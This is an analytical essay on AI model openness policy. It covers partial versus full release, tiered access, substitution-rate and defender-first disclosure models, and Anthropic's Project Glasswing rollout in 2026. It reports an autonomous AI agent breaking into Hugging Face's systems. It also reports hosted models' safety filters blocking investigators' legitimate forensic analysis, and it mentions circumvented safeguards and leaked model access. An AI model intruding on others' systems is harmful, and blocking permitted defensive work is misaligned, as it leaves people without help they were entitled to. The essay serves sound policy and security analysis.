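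Economic reform in the Soviet Union is an example of how mixing two systems can be harmful. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) models a planned economy in which producers may sell to private firms at any price but to state firms only at official prices. To use invented numbers, suppose a tonne of steel is worth 10 to a state tractor factory and 6 to a private workshop. Under central planning, the factory gets the steel because the plan assigns it. In a free market, the factory gets it by offering more than 6. After a partial reform, the factory may pay only the official price of, say, 4, so the steelmaker sells to the workshop for 5, and the economy loses the difference in value between the two uses, which is 4. Neither pure system has this loss. An enforceable delivery quota would remove it, so mixing does not have to be harmful. The paper uses its model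 to explain why partial reform failed in Russia but worked in China.

Some people accuse developers of open-weight models of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* observes that if the accusation is true, the open models are in effect free-riding on the closed companies. This might weaken the companies that pay for the research, or it might give the public good models at a low price. Even if the accusation is true, the interaction between open and closed developers could make a mixture of the two either better or worse than the average of full openness and full control.

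Data may also fail to support a claim that the middle is worst. In 1988 the economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill suggested that unemployment is highest where wage bargaining is partly centralised. They argued that an industry-wide union is strong enough to push up wages but represents too few people to worry about the effect on the rest of the economy. A national union has to worry about that effect, and a union in a single firm has to worry about the firm's competitors. The mechanism is plausible, and some early studies supported it. But Traxler (2003) rejected the pattern in *Bargaining (de)centralization, macroeconomic performance and control over the employment relationship*, using data from 20 wealthy countries. Economists still disagree about wage bargaining after decades of statistics, so a plausible mechanism alone should not make anyone confident that the middle is worst for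 AI.

### When nobody can reach the ends

Another objection is that comparing a compromise with full openness or full control is pointless if neither is available. *Clopen AI*, by the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), noted that outsiders can hardly verify how much technical information a company is sharing, which makes either complete openness or complete secrecy difficult to enforce. AI use is already mixed, with open models accounting for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4 percent of the money, according to Mozilla figures reported by Tech Policy Press in 2026.

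The objection is right that an unreachable end is not a policy option, but the shape of the curve still matters when choosing among the reachable points. In the illustration where harm comes early and defence late, suppose that leaks keep x from falling below 0.1 and hardware costs keep it from rising above 0.7. The outcome is about −6.0 at 0.1 and −4.9 at 0.7, but near −8.7 around 0.35, so the best choice is the most open point within reach. If the upper limit were 0.6 instead, the outcome there would be about −6.6, and the most controlled point within reach would be better.

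Before policymakers in this situation start, they need to know how far they can get. A government that moves toward full openness from a level of 0.1 but stalls at 0.4 has made things worse, and it cannot go back because nobody can recall published weights. A government that tries to impose control on a partly open world faces the same obstacle. Moving gradually is usually cautious, but it is risky when the early steps do harm and the benefits come only at the end.

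Even full openness will not bring the expected improvement if most defenders remain unable to act. People who favour openness because partial openness is bad therefore have to show that the other conditions for openness can be met.

### Being open about some things and not others

Krakovna thinks that complete openness and complete secrecy are both "really bad" and recommends deciding separately how open to be about each kind of information. For example, a developer could publish the code that defines an AI system's goal and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check whether the goal represents society's values without being able to build the system.

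The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) makes the fullest case for this kind of selection in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He recommends sharing methods for controlling AI systems and analyses of their risks, as long as this does not reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because it is usually obvious when a system doesn't work but may not be obvious when it is unsafe. Outside researchers can correct this bias, and they may also care more about the public good. Bostrom also welcomes openness about a project's goals, plans and governance. If rivals expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race, they have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

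He finds openness about capabilities harder to judge, since it helps society prepare but may also intensify competition. He has the most doubts about openness of scientific results and source code. Publishing these has near-term benefits, but close to the arrival of superintelligent AI it could narrow the leader's advantage and leave the leader no time for safety work. He does not list weights, which became a central issue later, but by the same reasoning they would belong with source code.

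The argument that the middle can be worse than both ends has little force when a company publishes its testing methods and governance plans but keeps its model weights secret. Publishing a testing method does not make the weights easier to steal, and an attacker gains little from reading plans for an ethics board. The argument has more force when one kind of openness requires another, for instance if a safety test can be published only along with the dangerous answers it looks for.

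Bostrom also identifies a drawback of partial openness over time. A developer might publish its code while AI is weak and stop when it becomes dangerous. This keeps the option of caution, but openness that the developer can end at any moment doesn't reassure others that they will share in the benefits of advanced AI, which is one reason to want openness. The developer therefore loses some of the trust that might have made its rivals cautious too.

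### The case for tiers

Under tiered release, access depends on the model instead of the type of information. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to set risk thresholds. Most models would fall below them and could remain open. If a model exceeded them but was valuable to science, the developer would let approved researchers either download it, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data, or work with it in a closed computing environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

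Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would put regulators in charge instead of developers and sort AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning would have limited capabilities, open weights and anonymous users. Systems for research and development would require more identification and monitoring as they became more capable. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations through hosted access. Regulators would assess each system's capability, autonomy, intended sector, declared purpose and safety record. The most worrying of these would determine the tier, so a developer could not get a dangerous model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

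Both schemes are appealing because they would keep most models out of the middle. Weak models would be fully open and the most dangerous ones tightly controlled, so each would get the regime that suits it. The averaging argument then supports tiers. If the tiers do not affect each other, their combined result is a sum of good results and can be better than the result of treating all models alike.

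However, the tiers affect each other. Toh and Jain themselves stress that testing a published model reveals little about later versions of it, since others can remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars of computing, combine it with other models or give it tools. A system that belongs in the open tier at release may not belong there a year later, and by then no regulator can move it. Toh and Jain would place a system in a higher tier if its safeguards can be removed, which would mean restricting many models that are now open.

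Some critics object to the top tier itself. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that a lasting gap between open and closed models would make businesses and the public depend on a few companies for a critical technology. Regulators might limit those companies' power by setting the terms of access, as Toh and Jain intend, but the regulators would then need oversight too.

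Access tiers would also be hard to enforce. Across borders, Toh and Jain would rely on a standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules of the internet. Companies follow those rules because otherwise their products would not work with everyone else's. A developer that ignored an access tier would not face that problem and might gain customers. If even one capable developer did this, the top tier would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only until that developer caught up. The value of the delay would depend on whether defenders or attackers made better use of it.

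## When restrictions delay defenders more than attackers

Withholding a model delays only those without a substitute. A state or a large criminal group may get around the restriction by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying hosted access through a middleman, or making do with a rival's model. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software has less money and time to look for a substitute, so a restriction meant to slow down attackers may slow down their targets more.

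Hosted models can also refuse to help defenders who are allowed to use them. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The staff finished the work within hours on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Commey, the intruder was mainly an internal OpenAI research model under test with reduced safeguards, so it was not blocked in the same way. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model of their own ready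 before an attack, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

### A model of unequal waiting

Commey turns the argument about delay into a mathematical model. A laboratory has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and three groups could use it. Sophisticated attackers have the means to pursue a substitute if the laboratory withholds the system. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who each protect their own systems. The laboratory chooses one of four policies:

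- controlled access, where people can use the system only on the laboratory's terms;
- a defender-first window, where selected defenders get it before the public does;
- safeguarded open weights, which anyone can download, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove;
- minimally restricted open weights, which anyone can download without those safeguards.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random wait. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long the search has lasted, so the wait follows an exponential distribution with rate λ and average 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. With these rates, defenders still find a substitute first about 42 percent of the time.

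Early access is worth more than late access. Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so a month of access a year from now counts about 70 percent as much as a month today. The discounted time that a group can expect to have a substitute is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

This comes to 2.09 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for permanent access from the first day. The formula's value rises with λ at any discount rate, so withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster.

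A policymaker may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. Release adds to what a group can do at time t only if the group still has no substitute, which has probability e^(−λt). If the system is worth q to the group, release adds q × e^(−λt) on average. With q = 1 for everyone, release adds 0.39 to sophisticated attackers' capability after one year and 0.50 to defenders' capability.

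Opportunistic attackers gain more from release than sophisticated attackers or defenders do. They have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release adds nearly the full 1 to their capability. Release can also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers would need five years to find a substitute and defenders would need eight months, so release adds 0.82 to the attackers' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. In another, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the system is five times as useful to attackers, so they still gain slightly more.

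### The point at which release becomes better

The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the less the laboratory achieves by withholding its AI system. In a simplified version of the model, where harm is proportional to capability, Commey derives the substitution rate above which release is better than control.

Let θ be the net loss from release if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with the system from the first day. Under control they still do a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of that harm, because they eventually find a substitute. Release breaks even when this fraction equals θ, which gives the threshold

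λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

As an invented example, suppose the loss is 6 and the harm is 10. Then θ is 0.6 and the threshold is about 0.53 a year, or an average wait of 1.9 years. Attackers need only 1.05 years, which is shorter than that wait, so release is better. If the loss were 8, the threshold would be 1.4 a year, or an average wait of less than nine months, and control would be better.

There is no threshold when θ is above 1 or below 0. If θ is above 1, opportunistic misuse and permanent losses make release worse even if sophisticated attackers get a substitute immediately. If θ is below 0, the benefits of wide access make release better even if those attackers never get a substitute.

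### Which policy does best

In the full model, harm grows more than proportionally as attackers pull ahead of defenders. Defenders are more effective when more of them take part, so wide access has a benefit that a few well-equipped defenders cannot supply. Safeguards on open weights deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, do nothing against sophisticated attackers, and make the system 13 percent less useful for defence. Welfare is the benefits of access minus both the harm and a one-time loss from releases that nobody can recall.

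Commey calculated welfare at the baseline and then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread over ranges on either side of it.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

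With the other baseline values held fixed, controlled access beats safeguarded open weights when sophisticated attackers need about three years or more to find a substitute. It beats minimally restricted weights however quickly those attackers find one, because opportunistic misuse does so much harm.

The amount of opportunistic misuse affects the ranking more than the attackers' speed does. Controlled access is best in 25.3 percent of the combinations in the slowest quarter of attacker speeds and 12.9 percent in the fastest. It is best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent of those with the most. Someone who argues for release only on the grounds that foreign intelligence agencies will get the capability anyway therefore overlooks opportunistic misuse, which matters more to the ranking.

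The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins 7.7 percent of the time. With wider ones, it wins 32.3 percent of the time, close to the 33.4 percent for safeguarded open weights. Commey also chose the baseline values for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

### When a restricted policy is worse than both ends

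At the baseline, the two compromises (the defender-first window and safeguarded weights) are better than both controlled access and minimally restricted weights. Commey reports which policy comes first for each set of inputs but not how often a compromise comes last, though readers can work out particular cases from the published equations.

Controlled access in this model is a form of partial openness because it restricts only one laboratory and leaves substitutes available. Under full control, nobody could find a substitute, so both rates would be zero. Setting them to zero and lowering the yearly harm of opportunistic misuse from 0.62 to 0.3 gives the following comparison.

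| Arrangement | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Full control, with no substitutes for anyone | −1.12 |
| One laboratory withholds, with substitutes at the baseline rates | −1.42 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.04 |

Withholding by one laboratory is now worse than both full control and open release. This holds whenever the harm from opportunistic misuse is below about 0.44 a year. But another form of partial openness, immediate release with safeguards, scores −0.76 with these inputs, the best of all the options.

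Withholding that leaks does badly because of the periods in which attackers have a substitute and defenders don't. Compared with full control, those periods add 0.35 to the loss, while periods in which only defenders have one subtract 0.09. In this model, a substitute that only attackers have adds more harm than one that only defenders have prevents, so slowing attackers to the defenders' speed would only reduce the total loss from 0.31 to 0.21. To match full control against attackers at the baseline speed, defenders would have to find substitutes about twice as fast as the attackers do.

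The table assumes that enforcing full control has no downsides and that nobody abuses it. If policing everyone and concentrating so much power lowered its score by more than 0.31, full control would be worse than leaky control. Full control's score would rise to −0.46 if controllers kept attackers out but let defenders in at the baseline rate.

Safeguarded open weights can also score below both controlled access and minimally restricted weights, though this takes more changes to the baseline. In one such case, sophisticated attackers need four years to find a substitute, there is little opportunistic misuse (0.15 a year), and wider access brings half the extra benefits. The safeguards make the system 20 percent less useful for defence, and both kinds of release carry the same permanent loss of 0.38. All of these values are within Commey's main ranges. Controlled access then scores −0.96,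 minimally restricted weights −0.93, and safeguarded weights −1.11. The safeguarded release gives sophisticated attackers a system they could not have had for years, hampers defenders, and prevents little opportunistic misuse because there was little to begin with. A defender-first window scores −0.94, but it too falls below both alternatives if delay does twice as much harm as in the baseline.

### How long substitutes take to appear

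Evidence about the real rates is indirect. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from February 2026, and about as well on the networks as one from November 2025. The leading open-weight models were therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

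Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is a direct example. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of that class within six to twelve months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that comparable models had arrived. That was about five months after Mythos Preview appeared, less than half the average wait Commey assumes for sophisticated attackers. Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind Mythos Preview, so it may have been a good substitute for some tasks but not others.

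Defenders had to wait during those months. By June, Anthropic had given or was giving access to about 200 organisations, but it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported complaints from companies left out of the initial rollout. These companies supply the control systems of critical infrastructure, a frequent target of hackers.

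But GLM-5.3 does not fit Commey's model, which assumes that attackers and defenders search separately for a substitute and that their waits are independent. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, so both groups got it at the same moment, which the model rules out. If most substitutes arrive as public downloads, attackers may be the only ones with a substitute for just a short time, and withholding does less damage than the calculations above suggest. The unequal delay then comes from theft and other routes open only to attackers, and nobody has published a measurement of how long those routes take.

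Having the weights does not protect anyone by itself, so some inequality remains after a download. Commey tests this by adding delays of up to nine months between release and effective use. With these delays, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window at the baseline only if defenders put the system to use sooner than sophisticated attackers do. Attackers may well be quicker. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to identify flaws in the Firefox browser from published fixes. For about $1,000 in computing, the model built a working attack before users had received the fixes.

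The harm from opportunistic misuse, which strongly affects the ranking, is just as uncertain. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn of 2026 that a public release of Mythos Preview in April would have caused more attacks but no disaster, since little seemed to have changed a month after the release of GLM-5.3. A wave of serious software flaws then became public in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but is less sure that "fine" is the right word for what is coming.

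### Marginal risk, and the rival who will publish anyway

Commey's comparison is a version of an older idea, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for assessing it, which cover the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easy the added risk is to defend against, and the remaining uncertainties. Six of seven earlier studies of misuse left some of these steps incomplete. In November 2026, most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with the available alternatives, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

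In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk in creating fake sexual images of real people. Their judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers. Commey's model does not include that assumption. Commey also weighs the benefits of release against the risks, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged they could not do with their framework.

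Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, identified most of the relevant factors for published research. Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the discovery and would not have made it anyway. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. With model weights, this includes people who can run a model but cannot afford to train one. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because states may need no help even when many less capable attackers do.

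Knowledge of a flaw helps defenders only if a remedy exists and can spread. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, so owners could do little with the information. A software company, by contrast, can often fix a flaw in weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI would be more like the locks. Criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, exploit people's trust in familiar voices, which a software update can't change.

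Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with the marginal-risk approach about how to treat rivals' releases. A laboratory that measures only marginal risk can say that its release adds little because another laboratory will soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this consideration and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory relies on the others to publish, each release may seem harmless even though the releases together spread a dangerous capability.

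Commey includes rivals' releases in the rates and treats them as given. This is reasonable for a laboratory that cannot influence its rivals, but a government or a group of laboratories could change the rates. The result depends on whose rate they change. Better protection against theft mainly slows attackers. If it lengthened their average wait from about one year to four, with everything else at the baseline, welfare under controlled access would rise from −1.46 to −1.02, above that of safeguarded open weights. An agreement not to publish weights slows both attackers and defenders. If it halved both rates, attackers would be ahead for about nine months on average instead of four and a half, and welfare would fall to −1.51. If it stopped all substitutes, welfare would be −1.15. Welfare could therefore be lower under a half-effective agreement than under a complete one or none.

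## Giving defenders access before everyone else

The strongest argument for partial openness is that it can give defenders a head start. If the people who maintain important software get a powerful model some months before the public does, they can repair flaws while attackers still have weaker tools. Immediate release would give attackers the model at the same time, and keeping it from everyone would leave the flaws in place until somebody else builds a similar model. The idea comes from software security, where researchers have long had to decide when to publish a flaw.

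### The 90-day convention

Someone who finds a security flaw in a company's program can publish it immediately or tell only the company. Publishing immediately warns users, but it also shows attackers where to look before a fix exists. Telling only the company avoids alerting attackers, but the company then has little reason to hurry, and someone else may find the flaw before it is fixed.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and never publishing it. A coordinator tells the vendor about the flaw and sets a date for publishing it, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The best date gives the vendor time to write a patch but is close enough that the prospect of publication makes the vendor write it sooner. The software industry settled on 90 days. If the patch comes earlier, the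 convention, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is to publish about 45 days after the patch so that users have time to install it.

The deadline can be better than both extremes because it changes the vendor's behavior. But a patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old program with the new one, and many users install patches late. Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for new flaws takes attackers little effort. If it takes a lot of effort, silence hides the flaw from attackers who would not have found it themselves.

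AI makes software flaws easier to find, which weakens the case for keeping them secret but also shortens the head start that a disclosure deadline gives. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for the old system to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before others rediscover it, and attackers must need longer to turn a patch into an attack than users need to install it. AI makes all three harder to meet. The paper therefore proposes giving defenders their head start earlier, by letting them use the model itself first.

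### A race in which the defender has more to do

In the game, the laboratory moves first and commits to a window of W weeks, during which defenders have the new model and attackers have only the previous one. A window of zero is a public release. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which keeps both sides on the previous model throughout.

An attacker and a defender then race over one to three flaws for 48 weekly rounds. Each side attempts one step a round, with a chance of success that depends on the model that side is using. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an attack, which it can then use every week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take another nine weeks to install it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to the flaw. Each attack does damage in proportion to the share of users without the patch.

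Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards. They find the best play for both sides in every possible position in the last week, use that to find the best play in the week before, and so on back to the start. They repeat this for every window the laboratory could choose and compare the results.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the published weekly probabilities of success are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an attack, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping always takes one week. A step with weekly probability p takes 1/p weeks on average, so an attacker with that model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The other average times for a single flaw are calculated the same way, leaving out attacks built from patches.

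| Policy | Model each side has | Weeks until an attack is ready | Weeks until a patch ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Public release | both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Window | defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but it doubles the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. An early-access window for defenders puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead instead.

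Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to having fewer steps to complete, but by their figures the lead is recent. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the attacker would need about 39 weeks and the defender about 35. The attacker had fewer steps then too, but building an attack was so hard that the defender would still finish first. The case for giving defenders a window therefore depends on what the model is good at, and Mythos Preview improved most at attack.

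In the full game, the defender's welfare depends much more on the capability gap between the two sides than on the level they share. Upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's welfare, which goes from −13.79 to −13.22. (One unit is the damage from a week's attack when no user has the patch.) If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare is −9.47.

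The best period of early access for defenders is 12 weeks when there is one flaw and 24 weeks when there are two. Compared with public release, the 24-week period improves the defender's welfare by 3.48. Landolt and colleagues count each week of delay as a loss of 0.05 to the laboratory, or 1.2 in all, so the net gain is about 2.3. In this model, early access for defenders is better than both public release and an embargo.

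### The assumptions behind the result

Landolt and colleagues tested the result by randomly varying the capability figures 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next, and solving the one-flaw game again each time. Some window of early access for defenders was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the median window was 12 weeks and prevented 23 percent of attacks. For the smaller step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, a window prevented only 14 percent.

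These tests cover uncertainty about capabilities but not about the rest of the model, and they probably understate the uncertainty they do cover. The figures are estimates by GPT-5.1, which played five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. All five read the same benchmark results. Because GPT-5.1 played every role, the five are likely to share its mistakes, so the spread between their answers is a poor measure of how far off they might all be.

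The defender in the game can also see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues accept that this makes the defender too strong, but argue that it does not change the choice of policy because the protection comes from better tools rather than better information. That is plausible, though they do not solve a version of the game in which the attacker's progress is hidden.

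The answer depends more on the loss from delay. Landolt and colleagues had no data on this loss, so they found the range in which an intermediate window is best and chose a value inside it. If the loss were much larger, the laboratory should release at once. If there were no loss, no policy would beat keeping attackers behind for all 48 weeks, since weaker tools never help an attacker. The game therefore gives a reason to let defenders go first, but the date on which everyone else should follow depends on an assumed number.

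This also limits what the result shows about full control. An embargo keeps the model from both defenders and attackers, but a government with full control could let defenders use it permanently. In the game, that would be an early-access period that never ends, and its only disadvantage would be the loss from delay.

The assumption that most favours giving defenders early access is that attackers cannot get the new model, or anything as good, through a leak or from a rival developer until the window closes. The game also has a single defender who can repair every flaw, while most real defenders are not in any access programme.

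### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual precedent for using time in this way. Commey counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of the model and its publication of the largest version. But that release did not put defenders ahead, because GPT-2 wrote text and no selected group could have shipped a patch against misleading text. Later developers of open-weight models mostly did not wait. In three of four later releases that Commey examines, the weights came out on the day of the announcement, and in the fourth they came out eleven days later.

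Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is much closer to what Landolt and colleagues describe. The company withheld the model from the public but offered selected defenders hosted access under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

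Mozilla had the clearest success. It fixed 271 Firefox bugs with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, according to the company's account quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Users got the fixes while the model was still closed to the public. After a month, Anthropic said the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in total, and several partners reported finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

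Open-source software did less well. Anthropic scans it with Mythos Preview and other Claude models and reports what it finds to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. At the launch in April, over 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched. The company has published a running count since May. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, has an early version, and Anthropic (2026) has a recent one.

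| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with a reported flaw | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reports with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reports without a patch tripled. The real backlog is somewhat smaller than these figures because some reports were only days old in November, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and 3,225 reports went out with no independent check, so some may be false alarms. Still, several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

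Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, which runs on Anthropic's publicly available models, used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Landolt and colleagues found that in their game, the rates of writing and testing patches affect the outcome more than any other capability. Help with testing patches may be more useful to a volunteer with a backlog of bug reports than early access to a model that finds more bugs.

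In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Later that month it split its newest model generation into Fable 5, which everyone could use, and Mythos 5, which only Glasswing partners could use, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Within days, the American export order shut out the partners along with everyone else. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, Fortune reported. The partners had lost access to their newest tool for about two weeks because of a problem with the public model.

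### When the head start disappears

A window helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model and before the window closes. Commey derives the probability of this from two rates. Selected defenders put their protection in place at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years. The chance that defenders come first is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

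The fraction is the chance that defenders are faster than attackers, and the part in brackets accounts for the deadline. In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year, so a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If attackers also needed only five months, roughly the time it took for a comparable open-weight model to follow Mythos Preview, the chance of success would fall to about 51 percent, and a longer window would hardly raise it. If defenders needed two years and attackers three months, the chance would be 11 percent even if the laboratory never released the model.

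A long window may therefore give little protection. Commey recommends ending a window when milestones are met, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than on a set date. The models don't provide a reliable date. Commey's baseline gives a best window of 1.72 years, more than three times Landolt and colleagues' 24 weeks. Commey warns against treating the 1.72 years as advice because it is so close to the model's two-year maximum.

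Recipients can also leak access. Tech Brew (2026) reported that members of a Discord chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from information that hackers had taken from another company. They had apparently not used it for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later. Anthropic could revoke their access once it found out, whereas a leak of the weights would have permanently ended the defenders' head start.

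Giving more defenders early access makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking access during the window. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 39 percent. With 200, it is 87 percent. A small programme is easier to keep secure but leaves most defenders out, so the best size depends on how much protection the added defenders bring.

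### A window that only postpones release

If nobody repairs anything during the window, waiting produces only an average of control and release. Let C be the value of permanent control and O the value of immediate release, both discounted at a rate ρ. If the only effect of the window is to move the release to time τ, its value is

(1 − e^(−ρτ)) × C + e^(−ρτ) × O.

This average lies between C and O. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, a one-year wait gives control a weight of about 0.3 and release a weight of about 0.7. If control is worth 10 and release 12, the window is worth about 11.4, so the laboratory would do better to release at once.

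An early-access window is better than both full openness and full control if defenders use the time well. If a year of repairs raises the value of the later release from 12 to 16, the window is worth about 14.2. It is worse than both if defenders make no repairs and the delay itself causes losses. A loss of 2 would lower the window's value from 11.4 to 9.4.

This has to be a harm that neither permanent secrecy nor immediate release would cause. The benefits that the public misses during the wait do not count, because C already includes them. A backlog of known but unrepaired flaws might count. Under permanent secrecy nobody compiles such a list, and under immediate release everyone can start on repairs together. During an early-access window, records of serious flaws build up at the laboratory, its security contractors and the maintainers, and anyone who steals them learns what to attack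 without needing the model. The 4,458 reports with no known patch are the closest real measure of this danger. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen such reports, so this harm is possible but undocumented.

### Who gets to be a defender

Someone has to decide who receives the model early, and for Mythos Preview it was mainly Anthropic. The company looks for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule is sensible when the partner makes software that others use, because those users get the fixes too. It does less for an organisation that runs unusual equipment or has to write its own fixes.

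The early choices were also open to criticism. Tech Brew pointed out that the Discord group had the model before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did. The new members in June reportedly included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). NATO has networks to defend, but some of its member states also attack other countries' networks, and attackers and defenders look for flaws in much the same way. Governments outside the alliance may not see everyone on the list as a defender.

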